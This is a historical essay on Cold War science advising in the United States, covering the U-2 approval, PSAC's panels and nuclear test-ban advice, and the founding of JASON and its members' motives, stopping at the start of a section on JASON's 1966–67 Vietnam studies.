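Kelly Johnson of Lockheed had already designed the aircraft that became the U-2. It was essentially a glider with a single jet engine, light enough to fly above 70,000 feet, where Soviet fighters could not reach it. The Air Force had rejected the design in favor of a modified bomber and another company's plane. Baker's Air Force panel decided in September 1954 that Johnson's plane was the right one, but the panel reported to the Air Force, which had just turned the plane down.

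Land had seen a drawing of the plane the month before, when he came to Washington to arrange briefings. By the end of October his group had worked out a complete system, with a new camera by Baker and thinner film from Kodak. They thought that military flights over the Soviet Union might provoke a war, and that the CIA should send unarmed planes without markings instead. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, was reluctant. He thought of intelligence as the work of agents and didn't like taking on projects that belonged to the military.

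So Land and Killian went to Eisenhower. Killian wrote in his memoirs that the president asked many hard questions, approved the aircraft, and insisted that rivalries between the services be kept out of the project. Land, interviewed thirty years later, remembered telling him that the plane would find and photograph the Bison fleet. Historians cannot date the meeting exactly; Welzenbach puts it in late October, but it may have taken place in early November. On November 5 Land wrote to Dulles urging him to accept the job. Land's group estimated that the whole system would take 20 months and cost $22 million.

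On November 24 Dulles sent the president a memorandum, CIA's *Reconnaissance* (1954), asking him to approve flights over the Soviet Union. He wrote that Killian, Land and four of Land's colleagues had "independently arrived at essentially the same conclusion" as the intelligence agencies. At 8:10 that morning Eisenhower met Dulles, the secretaries of state and defense, and the leaders of the Air Force; no scientist was listed as present. According to the minutes, Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1954), Eisenhower approved thirty aircraft at about $35 million and told the group to come back for "one last look" before any flights began.

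Dulles's word "independently" is an overstatement, because Land's group had been lobbying him for weeks. The two sides also did not fully agree, since Dulles proposed starting with a modified Canberra bomber and moving to the special aircraft next. The scientists had allies inside the government, including Gardner and several CIA officials, who had liked the Lockheed plane before Land heard of it. The scientists' main contribution was probably access to Eisenhower. Baker's earlier panel had made much the same technical case without success, but Land could take it to the president, the only person who could overrule both the Air Force and the head of the CIA.

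### What became of the panel's report

Eisenhower was afraid of leaks, so Killian left the U-2 out of the main report and put it in a separate one for a few readers. Another restricted report proposed a submarine that could fire missiles. Welzenbach says the Polaris submarines resulted from it, but the case for crediting the Navy's 1956 Nobska study is at least as strong.

The main report, *Meeting the Threat of Surprise Attack*, was 190 pages long and dated February 14, 1955. Eisenhower's National Security Council gave every department and agency until June to respond to its recommendations. On August 4 the council went through the responses one by one. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows in unusual detail what happens to expert advice after the government receives it.

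The government acted on some of the panel's advice. The council asked the Defense Department for an early briefing on how exposed the bomber force was, the panel's central worry. It also required a report by December 1 on a 1,500-mile ballistic missile, which the panel had recommended and the Pentagon had decided some years earlier not to push. Harold Stassen, the president's adviser on disarmament, thought the earlier decision now looked wrong. Eisenhower agreed that the country should exploit its overseas bases while it had them, but he wanted only a few such missiles as a threat and said he would never fight a war with thousands of them.

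The agencies rejected some other proposals, such as extending American territorial waters beyond three miles and letting antiaircraft crews fire freely at planes above a certain altitude, and the panel did not object. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained about the amount of paperwork for his department. Arthur Flemming, who ran the Office of Defense Mobilization, replied that the government should not ask outstanding scientists for a study and then ignore it. Eisenhower made the progress reports largely voluntary.

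The panel's influence lasted longest at the CIA. In its reply to the panel, *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel*, the CIA said it had created a permanent scientific board made up mostly of former panel members. Land chaired this board for almost a decade. In January 1956 Eisenhower also appointed Killian to head a new civilian board overseeing intelligence. The two men therefore supervised an agency whose most important technical project they had proposed, and they were not neutral. They wanted the CIA to separate its scientific work from its covert operations. When Richard Bissell, who had run the U-2 program, resisted in 1962, he lost their support and resigned soon afterward. In August 1963 the CIA opened a science directorate and used the civilian board's recommendations as its charter.

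### Sputnik and the move to the White House

On October 15, 1957, eleven days after the launch of Sputnik, Eisenhower met the Science Advisory Committee. Its chairman, Rabi, had known Eisenhower since his years as president of Columbia University, where Rabi taught. According to the minutes, which Rigden quotes, Rabi warned that the Soviets had "picked up tremendous momentum" and could pass the United States. Land asked the president to inspire young people to take up science. Rabi then proposed a presidential science adviser, and Eisenhower "acknowledged that it might be good". Killian added that the adviser would need a committee behind him, and the president agreed.

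The physicist Hans Bethe gave Rigden a more dramatic account of the hour. He said that Rabi had made six major points and that Eisenhower had understood them at once, turned to his aide and said, "You see that this is done." This is compatible with the minutes, though they show Eisenhower as open to a suggestion rather than giving an order on the spot. Either way, he acted quickly. In a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Killian recalled a telephone call from the White House chief of staff asking him to come to Washington. Eisenhower named him science adviser on November 7, and the committee moved to the White House as PSAC later that month.

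Physics History Network lists 17 people who joined PSAC in 1957, of whom ten had belonged to the earlier committee and six had worked on the Killian panel. Their position in the government had changed, however. Killian had an office close to the National Security Council's staff and attended the council's meetings, and he gave up the chairmanship of the intelligence board partly because he was now a paid government employee. He could take a panel's conclusions to the president without asking a department's permission.

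Welzenbach writes that Killian met Eisenhower almost daily and was one of the president's five most trusted advisers. Simmons writes that neither Killian nor George Kistiakowsky, the Harvard chemist who succeeded him in July 1959, was close to Eisenhower, though both had his deep respect and could see him easily. Simmons thinks the early advisers succeeded partly because they knew one another from the war and shared Eisenhower's main concerns. They were also politically useful to Eisenhower because they reassured a frightened public that competent people were looking after the missiles.

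### PSAC's panels and the Pentagon

In May 1959 the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) wrote Killian, who was about to leave, a secret list of its main actions. Many of the panels on the list were smaller than those of later years. The panel that judged the chances of the first American satellite launches had only three members, including the physicist Herbert York.

| Panel, 1958–59 | Chairman | Members | Main advice |
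|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | Kistiakowsky | 5 | Keep the Thor missile, end the rival Jupiter; develop solid fuel |
| Nuclear aircraft | Robert Bacher | 4 | Current technology cannot meet the Air Force's requirements; work on the reactor |
| Missile defense | Wiesner | 10 | Before 1965, dispersing and hardening targets is cheaper and surer |
| Submarine warfare | Harvey Brooks | 6 | Existing defenses cannot cope with submarines that launch missiles |
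| Space science | Edward Purcell | 5, later about 9 | Create a new civilian space agency |
| Military communications | William Baker | 5 | The services' plans overlap and duplicate one another |

The panels could also serve as a check on the agencies. The missile panel gave Killian an analysis of the whole ballistic missile program on March 4, 1958. He sent it to Eisenhower on March 8, and he and Kistiakowsky discussed it with the president on March 10. The secretary of defense did not receive his copy until March 18, so Eisenhower heard the outside opinion of the Pentagon's missiles first. That autumn, PSAC's staff sent the president and the budget director a paper on the technical weak points of the defense budget. *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President* reports his panel's view that the Army's Nike-Zeus missile defense could not help protect the bombers and missiles before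 1964 or 1965.

Outside panels did not always disagree with the government's own reviewers. Bacher's panel on the nuclear aircraft only confirmed what two groups inside the Defense Department had already found, and the Air Force kept the program going despite their agreement.

The members had good reason to list their recommendations but seldom recorded what the agencies did about them. The evidence of PSAC's influence is better for the civilian space agency. Eisenhower asked PSAC for a plan, and Purcell's panel proposed building a new agency on the existing aeronautics committee. Killian's office prepared the case for the National Security Council in March 1958, and Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) that year. Welzenbach and Simmons both credit PSAC with a large part in its creation.

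### Advising on a nuclear test ban

By 1957 Eisenhower wanted a treaty to stop nuclear testing before he left office. Radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests had become a national issue, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that the United States was being heavily criticized over it at the United Nations. The scientists who had advised Eisenhower earlier opposed a ban. In June 1955 he met Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, and Teller said that halting tests would be "a crime against humanity". Eisenhower's interest in a test ban did not originate with PSAC, but the committee gave him advice from scientists who had not already decided against one.

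On January 6, 1958, a PSAC panel told the National Security Council that the government needed to know what each side would lose if nuclear tests stopped and whether the United States could detect cheating. Eisenhower ordered studies of both questions. Bethe chaired a working group with members from the Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department, the CIA and PSAC, and on March 28 the group gave the council a report without recommendations.

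Eleven days later PSAC's members met at an Air Force base in Puerto Rico and spent three days discussing the report's implications. They concluded that stopping tests would leave the United States ahead of the Soviet Union in weapons technology for at least several years, a lead it could not otherwise keep. They recommended an agreement as soon as possible after the tests planned for that summer, which they said would be "greatly to the technical advantage of the U.S." Killian sent the paper to the cabinet committee that was preparing for a summit meeting.

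In the spring of 1958, Washington and Moscow agreed to let experts decide whether a monitoring system could catch violations of a nuclear test ban. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, a PSAC member, led the American delegation, with two other members and technical staff from the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department. The experts outlined a detection system, and on October 31 diplomats began negotiating a treaty that would rely on it. Bacher became deputy head of the American delegation to the treaty talks while remaining a PSAC member and a professor.

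The system was weakest at detecting underground explosions. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris, but a buried one may produce only a tremor, which must be distinguished from the thousands of earthquakes that seismographs also record. Late in 1958 the United States carried out another test series, Hardtack II, which included several underground explosions. The Air Force office that monitored foreign tests studied the tremors and found that the Geneva experts' conclusions about underground explosions needed substantial revision. Killian asked the Defense Department to have senior seismologists examine the data, and on January 5, 1959, PSAC published their conclusions through the White House.

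Lloyd Berkner and 13 others on another panel looked for ways to restore the capability that the Geneva system was supposed to have, and reported on how a country might conceal an underground test. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, led a group of 13 that studied tests far from the earth. When PSAC reviewed their work in March, it noted that hiding large tests would be very expensive but declined to judge what the expense meant for a treaty.

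Critics of this work have charged that the scientists presented policy advice as technical findings. The best evidence is the Puerto Rico paper, which called a treaty's advantage to the United States "technical." That advantage depends on what the Soviet Union would do without a treaty and on how much a lead in warheads is worth, which are questions of strategy, not physics. Bethe had also led the neutral study and then belonged to the committee that drew a policy from it, so a skeptic could reasonably ask how separate the two steps were. At Geneva, too, diplomats used the experts' outline of a detection system as their starting point.

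The charge is weaker when applied to the findings. The working group left out recommendations, and its members came from agencies that disagreed about a ban. When the new seismic data undercut the case for the treaty that PSAC favored, Killian had the data checked and PSAC published the result, which a committee bending its science to get a treaty would have been unlikely to do. The opponents also went beyond physics, as Teller's remark about humanity shows. The fair complaint is that PSAC's members held a view on policy and did not always make clear where the physics ended and their policy views began.

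Fisk led another review of the Geneva system for the Kennedy administration in early 1961. In his *Letter from Fisk to McCloy*, sent to Kennedy's disarmament adviser on March 21, he wrote that the panel's members had taken part as individuals and did not represent their organizations. General Loper accepted all but the last of the report's seven sections and promised separate comments. Recording a partial dissent like this shows readers where agreement ends.

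Simmons credits Bethe's group with the scientific basis of the American position at Geneva and with Eisenhower's 1959 proposal to confine testing to underground explosions. The group's influence on the proposal is harder to establish, because Eisenhower had wanted a ban before he had a science adviser and was under pressure at home and abroad. Still, the treaty that Kennedy signed in 1963 reflected the difficulty of detecting underground tests, since it banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground. The United States continued to test underground, and JASON returned in 1995 to the question of whether the country could do without such tests.

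### Wiesner, pesticides and the Moon

Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser in 1961. Unlike his predecessors, Wiesner was a friend of the president he served, and much more assertive. He liked to boast that PSAC's panels let him judge weapons projects better than Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could, because McNamara had to rely on the military. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had built up a larger professional staff, and Wiesner saw the president alone on defense matters less often than Killian had.

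Wiesner also took PSAC into civilian problems. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson accused the chemical industry and the Agriculture Department of ignoring the harm that pesticides did to wildlife and perhaps to people. PSAC took up the subject, and its May 1963 report, *Use of Pesticides*, called for the government to reduce the use of long-lasting pesticides, with the aim of eventually eliminating them. The report gave Carson's warning official support and, unlike the papers on missiles, was public. Its effect on regulation is less certain, because the government did not ban most uses of DDT, the best known of these chemicals, until 1972.

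Work like this needed biologists, doctors and economists, so PSAC broadened its membership. Simmons, looking back after Nixon had abolished the committee, thought that losing a common wartime background had seriously damaged it, because its members were becoming strangers to one another and no longer shared a commitment to national security. But the old network could not have judged pesticides well, so PSAC would have had to choose between a narrower agenda and a less close-knit committee.

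Simmons found that Wiesner and PSAC played almost no part in Kennedy's decision of May 1961 to send astronauts to the Moon by 1970. The main force behind it was Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a separate White House council on space. The committee did argue about how to get there. Wiesner and his colleagues wanted NASA to assemble a large spacecraft in Earth orbit and fly all of it to the lunar surface and back. NASA preferred to leave the main craft orbiting the Moon while a small lander went down and returned to it, which required the two vehicles to meet in lunar orbit, far from any help. Wiesner thought this was too risky and argued with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun about it in front of reporters. NASA kept its plan and landed two astronauts that way in July 1969.

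## The founding of JASON and what physicists gained by advising

While Killian was setting up his White House office in late 1957, three Princeton professors were working on their own response to Sputnik. Eugene Wigner, a physicist, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who often advised the armed services, pressed John Wheeler to take the lead. Wheeler had worked on the reactors that made plutonium during the war and had run hydrogen bomb research at Princeton until 1953, but by 1957 he was working mainly on Einstein's theory of gravity. Wigner and Morgenstern were immigrants, and Wheeler later suspected that they had chosen him partly because a proposal would look better with a native-born American's signature.

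### Wheeler's laboratory

Many of Wheeler's letters from these months survive, and the historian Finn Aaserud (1988) read them back to him in the interview *John Wheeler*, so this story depends less on memory than most accounts of JASON's origins. On December 11, 1957, Wheeler wrote to Killian, Rabi and other PSAC members about ARPA, the advanced research agency that the Pentagon was creating. He said he could not name any laboratory where physicists interested in national security would have proper facilities, good access to information and quick action on their results. He wanted a civilian laboratory, much larger than Los Alamos, to work for ARPA under contract. His main evidence was the nuclear weapons laboratories, without which, he argued, American bombs would be in the same state as American missiles.

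He set out the plan in detail on January 9, 1958. Scientists in defense work, he wrote, had "one hand tied behind their backs" and the other taped up except for one finger. His model was DuPont, the chemical company that had built the wartime reactors. An "initiation laboratory" at the top would do the most basic work, and several specialized laboratories below it, possibly including Los Alamos, would turn its ideas into weapons and equipment.

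Some people liked the plan, including Marvin Stern, a mathematician at the aircraft maker Convair. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, was less encouraging. He described his former defense research group as a few good men and "50 shoe clerks", which Wheeler took as a warning about what happens to permanent institutions. Wolfgang Panofsky, the Stanford physicist who had led one of PSAC's test ban panels, wrote in Physics Today that physicists had little enthusiasm for a full-time organization. Wheeler later thought the services would have resisted it too, since a large new laboratory would have taken over some of their work. The services had much less reason to object to a few new people.

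### Project 137

By June 1958 the three professors were asking for something much smaller. According to the minutes of a June 3 trustees' meeting at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), they suggested thoroughly briefing a small group of scientists who were not working on military problems that summer, to find out whether the scientific community could do more for defense. Thirty years later, Wheeler could not remember whether he, Killian or Herbert York, ARPA's chief scientist, had thought of this first. He regarded it as a trial run for the laboratory.

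Twenty-two scientists met for three weeks that summer under the name Project 137. The number is roughly the inverse of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, and Wigner and Wheeler each claimed to have chosen it. Aaserud concluded from his research that the group met at a military base on the East Coast, although Wheeler once placed the session at Los Alamos. An East Coast location fits Wheeler's memory of presenting the results to Defense Secretary Neil McElroy at the National War College in Washington.

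The days began with briefings, and Albert Hill, the MIT physicist from the Hartwell study, did the most to find officers who would talk about real problems in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The members had Top Secret clearances, though one briefer avoided a question by saying the subject "wouldn't really be of interest to you." After the briefings, they worked on whatever had caught their attention. Wheeler recalled that Vietnam was much on their minds, but he was probably mixing in a later study, since the United States had only military advisers there in 1958.

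The most ambitious proposal came from Nicholas Christofilos, a Greek-American physicist who wanted to send orders to submerged submarines from an enormous antenna made of wires buried in the ground. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a short distance of the surface. Very long radio waves reach deeper, but sending them takes an antenna of that size. Wheeler put the cost in the billion-dollar range, and remembered Christofilos as ashamed of any idea that cost only $100,000. JASON studied such signals for the Navy in the 1970s and 1980s, and the plan was still making its way through the government when Aaserud interviewed Wheeler in 1988.

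Wheeler spent weeks alone at the Pentagon writing up 22 proposals, a period he called "miserable". A page in the physicist Charles Townes's files, probably from Wheeler's report, recommends that ARPA let a small center grow into an "advanced security research institute". The institute would be modeled on the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where visiting scholars live close to their work.

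York took the idea to IDA's trustees in October, then said he would back a center if Wheeler, Wigner and Morgenstern gave it a combined ten days a week. Wigner offered one day, and Morgenstern offered to work full time for a year. If full time meant five days, York still needed four from Wheeler, who would give one. Wheeler had been so unhappy about choosing between the center and his research that he almost wished a car would break his leg and settle it for him. On March 16, 1959, he wrote to York that if the center could not go ahead without him, it did not deserve to. He also wrote that his group of young physicists was the best he had ever had, and that research on gravity could not go ahead "in bits and crannies of time".

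That ended what Aaserud (1995), in *Sputnik and the "Princeton three"*, calls "the national security laboratory that was not to be". Wheeler had spent three weeks on Project 137, then several more on its report. But he would not give the work most of his time all year round, and few leading physicists were likely to do so if someone as committed as Wheeler would not.

### A consulting firm becomes JASON

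Three younger veterans of Project 137, Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner, had a different plan. They already earned money as consultants. Watson and Brueckner had worked at Los Alamos during their vacations, and Watson and Goldberger had advised Convair with Murray Gell-Mann, a theorist at Caltech.

Convair had shown how much companies wanted prominent scientists. *Interview of Marvin Stern* (Aaserud, 1987) describes how the company was building the Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, when a new firm called Ramo-Wooldridge claimed that aircraft makers were not up to the job. A Convair vice president told Stern to respond by hiring the top twenty scientists in the country. Stern's board included Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, three of the government's most prominent advisers.

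Watson and his friends therefore wanted a firm of their own. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Kenneth M. Watson* (1986), Wheeler, Stern and Townes persuaded them to form an advisory group instead within IDA, where Townes was then in charge of research. ARPA would fund the group, and IDA would employ its members. The founders gave up the chance of owning a business, but they kept control over whom they worked with and, largely, what they worked on. They also kept their professorships, which Wheeler's laboratory would have made difficult.

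IDA needed someone on the inside to look after the group. David Katcher, JASON's executive secretary, told Aaserud that Townes wanted the administration to suit the scientists' work rather than the managers' convenience. For about six months Townes edited every letter Katcher wrote to members, however trivial. Katcher had a physics degree but had made his career as an editor, and he thought his job was to protect the way scientists worked from "bureaucratic aggression".

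The group took shape in the fall of 1959 and held its first meeting in January 1960. Goldberger led it until 1966. The early members studied how to detect nuclear tests and whether a satellite could spot the heat of an enemy missile launch. Richard Blankenbecler, who joined within about a year, described the routine to Aaserud. Officials and scientists gave talks at weekend meetings in spring and fall, the steering committee picked suitable problems, and small groups worked on them for a month or so in summer. Members could also propose their own subjects, but Blankenbecler gave up after trying once or twice because he could not get the information he needed from the agencies.

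### What the work paid

Money drew scientists into consulting, but it can't have been the main reason they chose to advise the government. In 1972 Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist and antiwar activist, and several colleagues wrote a hostile pamphlet about JASON, which Parallel Narratives reprints. They conceded that consulting for industry had paid "extremely well" in the 1950s and that government fees had been very low. IDA could pay more than a government office would because it set its own rates. In estimating the cost of the Navy's summer studies, Marvin and Weyl assumed that members drew their normal salaries. A PSAC member worked only about two days a month, so few people can have joined a summer study or PSAC for the fee.

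According to Finkbeiner, JASON paid its members $850 a day in 2004, and they could have made ten times as much consulting for industry. Six five-day weeks would have brought in $25,500. A professor's ordinary pay is a fairer comparison. American universities usually pay for nine months, or about 195 working days, so $850 a day matches a nine-month salary of about $166,000. That was more than most professors earned in 2004, though some of JASON's stars probably earned as much. JASON's pay would have added much more to the income of a scientist without a research grant to cover the summer than to that of a scientist with one.

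The industrial figure needs some caution. It presumably applies to scientists whose skills companies wanted, and few companies would have paid $8,500 a day for six straight weeks. JASON members could also consult for companies during the rest of the year.

Blankenbecler said there was "some money" in JASON work, but "always more pain than it really was worth". This is easy to believe, since he readily admitted that he had worked on shock waves for the Stanford Research Institute as a graduate student for the money. By the time he joined JASON he had an academic job and, he said, little need for more money.

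### Duty after Los Alamos and Sputnik

Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022) quotes Wheeler on the "sense of doom" that followed the launch of Sputnik. He was already worried eight months earlier, in February 1957, when he told Senator Henry Jackson that America was falling behind Russia in training scientists and that its allies were even further behind. He joked that he was always surrounded by three Hungarians, Wigner, Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann, who kept him under guard until he did what needed doing.

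Younger members had not worked on the bomb, but many had learned physics from people who had. Blankenbecler was twelve when the war ended. His father had served in the Army, and he had lost relatives in the war. He told Aaserud that he joined JASON because he was "a very patriotic person", and he called the motive "rather naive". He said this twenty years after leaving JASON in disillusionment, when he had no reason to flatter JASON or himself, so his account is more credible than a loyal member's would be.

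Physicists who felt a duty to advise had different aims. Wheeler wanted stronger American weapons. Katcher thought that many members wanted peace above all, and that officials who did not understand the new weapons might be tempted to try them out. These choices were personal. During the war, Katcher had turned down three laboratories that asked him to join secret work they could not describe, because he thought nothing they did would reach the front. He joined the Army instead and never regretted it, though all three laboratories turned out to be building the atomic bomb.

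### Access to secrets

In his letter of December 1957, Wheeler made access to information a condition of useful work. A physicist outside the government could not know which problems were serious or what others had already tried. According to the 1972 pamphlet, industrial consultants felt too far from the center of power to affect policy. Killian's panel could ask the agencies for almost everything, and a clearance through JASON or PSAC gave physicists some of the same access.

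The practical value of this access was uneven. Blankenbecler found that ordinary members could not go into large parts of IDA, and he never learned whether this was "because they did something or because they didn't do anything." Someone at JASON also suggested that he look into making rain, and he began reading about it. He was then told to stop and say nothing about it because the government had started making rain in Southeast Asia, so he lost the chance to give an opinion on a real operation.

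None of these men said he enjoyed knowing secrets for their own sake, but people seldom admit that, and it may have mattered more than they said. Still, they complained about information they couldn't get for a particular problem, which suggests that they valued access mainly because it helped them solve problems.

### Good company and unfamiliar problems

Val Fitch, who later won a Nobel Prize and joined JASON, went to Los Alamos as an Army technician after three years of college. In his interview with the American Institute of Physics, he called the experience "pivotal" because he met so many great physicists there. JASON offered a similar experience each summer. Finkbeiner reports that members admire one another, enjoy working together on topics new to all of them, and compare it to being back in graduate school.

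Finkbeiner drew on members who kept coming back, but the early record mostly supports their accounts. Wheeler thought the people he met were as great a benefit of his outside work as any other. Blankenbecler, however, did not need JASON to see his friends and valued it for something else. He and Goldberger were working together on physics at Princeton in those years, but they joined different JASON groups because their interests differed.

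Blankenbecler valued the work itself. Wigner had told him that a scientist should take consulting money only for problems he would never study in his academic research, since otherwise he was cheating somebody. Blankenbecler therefore chose missile defense and radar over the mathematics of turbulence, which he could have published as a physicist. He found sonar the most interesting subject because it gave him more physics to think about. Some members, however, did exactly the same work at JASON as at home, and Blankenbecler doubted that even Wigner always followed his own rule.

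His strangest assignment came from the test ban negotiations. The United States had insisted for years that inspectors must be able to visit suspicious sites, but nobody had tried such an inspection. Officials chose a large area near the Four Corners, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet. One team planted evidence of a secret test, including a buried tank that slowly leaked short-lived radioactive material, and another team had three or four weeks to find it. Blankenbecler went as an observer because he was a mountaineer and, as he put it, "knew what a tent was". The inspectors' main difficulty was communicating with one another, so a psychologist became one of the most valuable people there, though Blankenbecler had thought it crazy to bring one. The exercise ended when a helicopter crashed and killed a geologist.

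Working on such a problem did little for a professor's career. None of Blankenbecler's academic publications drew on his JASON work. Katcher said he loved physics as a boy because it lets you define a problem and then work on it, and Blankenbecler seems to have liked JASON work for the same reason.

### Restraining the weapons

Panofsky, a JASON member from 1965, believed that most members were "for arms control at heart". He thought they served the military because objective analysis would make its decisions more rational, and that officers tolerated their politics because the analysis was good. Henry Kendall of MIT is one example. Aaserud's interview with him, *Henry Kendall* (1986), covers both his years in JASON, from about 1960 to 1973, and his work with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned publicly against missile defense.

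The founders' sponsors described the purpose differently. IDA wrote in its early literature, quoted in the 1972 pamphlet, that the institute arose from the realization that "International Communism is imperialistic in nature". Wheeler and Wigner would have agreed with that. JASON could include both kinds of scientist because both would calculate a radar's performance the same way, and the members never had to agree on what should follow from the result.

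It is much harder to establish whether the arms controllers restrained anything. Blankenbecler helped to design missile defenses and then wrote a paper showing how easily an enemy could defeat them. He thought this was one of the most important things JASON could tell the government. The members felt very good when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara decided against a defense of the missile force, but Blankenbecler doubted that their reports had much to do with the decision. He never followed a report after handing it in, and assumed that colleagues with other posts in Washington, such as Goldberger and Sidney Drell, would do so.

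Blankenbecler had a similar disappointment outside JASON. After the inspection exercise, Panofsky put him on a panel for the government's arms control agency. As he remembered it, the other members concluded that cheating on a test ban was impossible. He thought it would be easy for a country that did not much mind being caught. He could not change their minds, and he later regretted that he had stopped advising before he could pursue the question.

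Panofsky also thought that the military would listen to people whose outlook it didn't share, but Blankenbecler came to believe that the government "hires these consultants in order to prove its own case." There is evidence for each view. The test ban's supporters lost an argument they wanted to keep because of PSAC's seismic work, and Killian published the work anyway. But sponsors could always ignore a report they disliked, and the members could seldom tell when this happened.

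### Standing

An invitation to join JASON was a compliment from some of the country's best physicists, and Schwartz and his colleagues argued that JASON depended on making it one. They were not neutral. According to *Charles Schwartz* (Aaserud, 1987), Schwartz had attended the 1962 summer study as a junior member, worked on arms control there, and was not invited back. But members had also noticed the prestige of being asked. Blankenbecler knew that Goldberger and Wigner were always going to Washington, and he accepted almost as soon as Goldberger asked him.

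Membership could also lead to other positions. SNAC's catalog summary, *Oral history interview with Marvin L. Goldberger* (1986), lists JASON as a training ground for PSAC among the topics, and Goldberger later joined PSAC. Blankenbecler's one-off job in the desert led to a place on a national panel. This was one of JASON's purposes, since the founders wanted a new generation to take over from the physicists of Los Alamos. Because advising could advance a career, it is hard to tell ambition from public service, even for the advisers themselves.

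The prestige was odd, though, because most of the work was secret. Katcher said that nearly everything he had done over 30 or 40 years was either anonymous or classified. Outsiders could know that a physicist belonged to JASON but usually not whether he had done anything useful there.

### Time, silence and family

Physicists who advised the government mainly lost time for research. Wheeler had arranged a sabbatical for the spring of 1958 and spent much of it on the laboratory proposal. He said he might have got some physics done if he had taken it in Peking. During the hydrogen bomb work, he had stayed up all night with a colleague to finish a paper on the atomic nucleus, and he was sorry that he never had time to develop the subject with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr.

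Advisers also tended to underestimate how much time the work would take. Senator Jackson told Wheeler in 1957 that his committee would take two or three days that year, but it took far more. Howard Robertson, a Princeton physicist, said when he moved to Caltech that he would lose less time to Washington there. He was soon spending as much time in the capital as before, and the journey was longer.

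These interruptions sometimes helped a physicist's research. Wheeler said he kept plowing the same furrow unless something interrupted him. He changed fields after both of his long spells of weapons work, and the second change took him to gravity, where he did much of his best-known research. He still refused when York proposed a third interruption, so he evidently did not think the benefit was reliable.

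Secrecy denied physicists the ordinary rewards of their work. Blankenbecler returned his classified papers to JASON and, as far as he knew, kept none of the others. Wheeler had no copy of the Project 137 report he had written, and in 1988 he urged Aaserud to request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Secrecy also left members unable to defend themselves. When young French scientists interrupted a lecture in Paris in 1972 to ask Gell-Mann about his work for the Pentagon, he replied, "I am not free to answer," according to Science for the People.

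A mistake with secret papers could also be dangerous. While Wheeler was running the hydrogen bomb project at Princeton, he took classified documents on the night train to Washington. He had no locked compartment, so he read them in his berth, and in the morning one was missing. Security officers had the railroad car towed away and searched it, but they never found the paper. By Wheeler's account, President Eisenhower made the Atomic Energy Commission stand while he lectured them about it. Wheeler remained an adviser and had a Top Secret clearance for Project 137 a few years later. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 though he had lost no documents, so the penalties depended a good deal on having trusted friends in Washington.

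Some of the burden of advising fell on physicists' wives and children. When Wheeler went to consult an MIT physicist about the laboratory, they could only meet on a Sunday, and he remembered his host and hostess as "worn to a frazzle". Finkbeiner lists family life, career and six weeks of every summer among the sacrifices that members named in 2011. Wheeler thought JASON met in California because it was a pleasant place for families to spend the summer. The founders had designed the arrangement for professors whose families could move with them, and in 2011 only about a tenth of the members were women.

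### People who refused or left

Most of this testimony comes from people who joined JASON and often stayed for years. Aaserud chose his interviewees because they had taken part in the events, so the testimony includes few scientists who turned down an invitation. The best substitutes for their accounts are the explanation Wheeler wrote when he refused in 1959 and the recollections of members who left.

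Members left JASON for different reasons. Brueckner, one of the three founders, had left by 1966, according to SNAC's *Oral history interview with Keith Allan Brueckner* (1986). Schwartz did not leave by choice, and he became one of JASON's fiercest critics. Blankenbecler stopped attending in about 1967 because of the Vietnam War. He did not write a resignation letter, partly to avoid publicity and partly because he would have liked to keep contributing. He later refused requests to return.

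His general view of advising, which had little to do with the war, was that scientists should advise the government for a while, then quit, learn some more physics and perhaps return, because a professional consultant soon has no idea what is going on in the rest of the country. JASON's founders had instead made membership open-ended. Sponsors came to value the resulting institutional memory, but long-serving members also depended on the same officials for information summer after summer.

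At least two years after Blankenbecler had stopped working for JASON, IDA's president wrote to him to say he was sorry to hear of his resignation. Blankenbecler, who had not known that he was still a member, replied that officials would announce that experts at IDA or JASON had studied a problem, then give a decision that went against the experts' advice. He proposed that IDA refuse any research contract that did not let it correct such claims in public. JASON's steering committee discussed his letter in January 1971, but he never got a reply.

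## JASON's Vietnam studies of 1966 and 1967

By the spring of 1966, American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam for a year. Some JASON members doubted that the bombing was achieving anything and wanted to find the government a way out of it. According to Seymour Deitchman's *An Insider's Account*, George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara whether he would welcome a study, and McNamara agreed. Deitchman worked for IDA, which held JASON's contract, and had just spent two years running the Pentagon's research program for the war. He wrote his account almost forty years later and warns that his memory may be faulty.

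The Pentagon paid for JASON's studies as a block and let the members choose the subjects, and Deitchman never heard of the Pentagon rejecting one. The members disagreed about the war. In *What is JASON?*, the physicist Steven Weinberg recalls that some saw the war as a military problem they could help with and others as a nasty business best ended by winning. He belonged to a third group, which wanted nothing to do with it.

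JASON worked with scientists from Cambridge, Massachusetts, among them Kistiakowsky and Jerrold Zacharias, who had led Project Hartwell. They planned the study at a girls' school in Massachusetts and spent about six weeks of the summer in an empty dormitory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Deitchman remembers three questions: whether the bombing and the wider strategy of wearing down the enemy were working, whether a barrier could stop men and supplies from reaching South Vietnam, and whether it made sense to close the supply routes with nuclear weapons. Most of the supplies came down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths through Laos.

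### What the bombing had achieved

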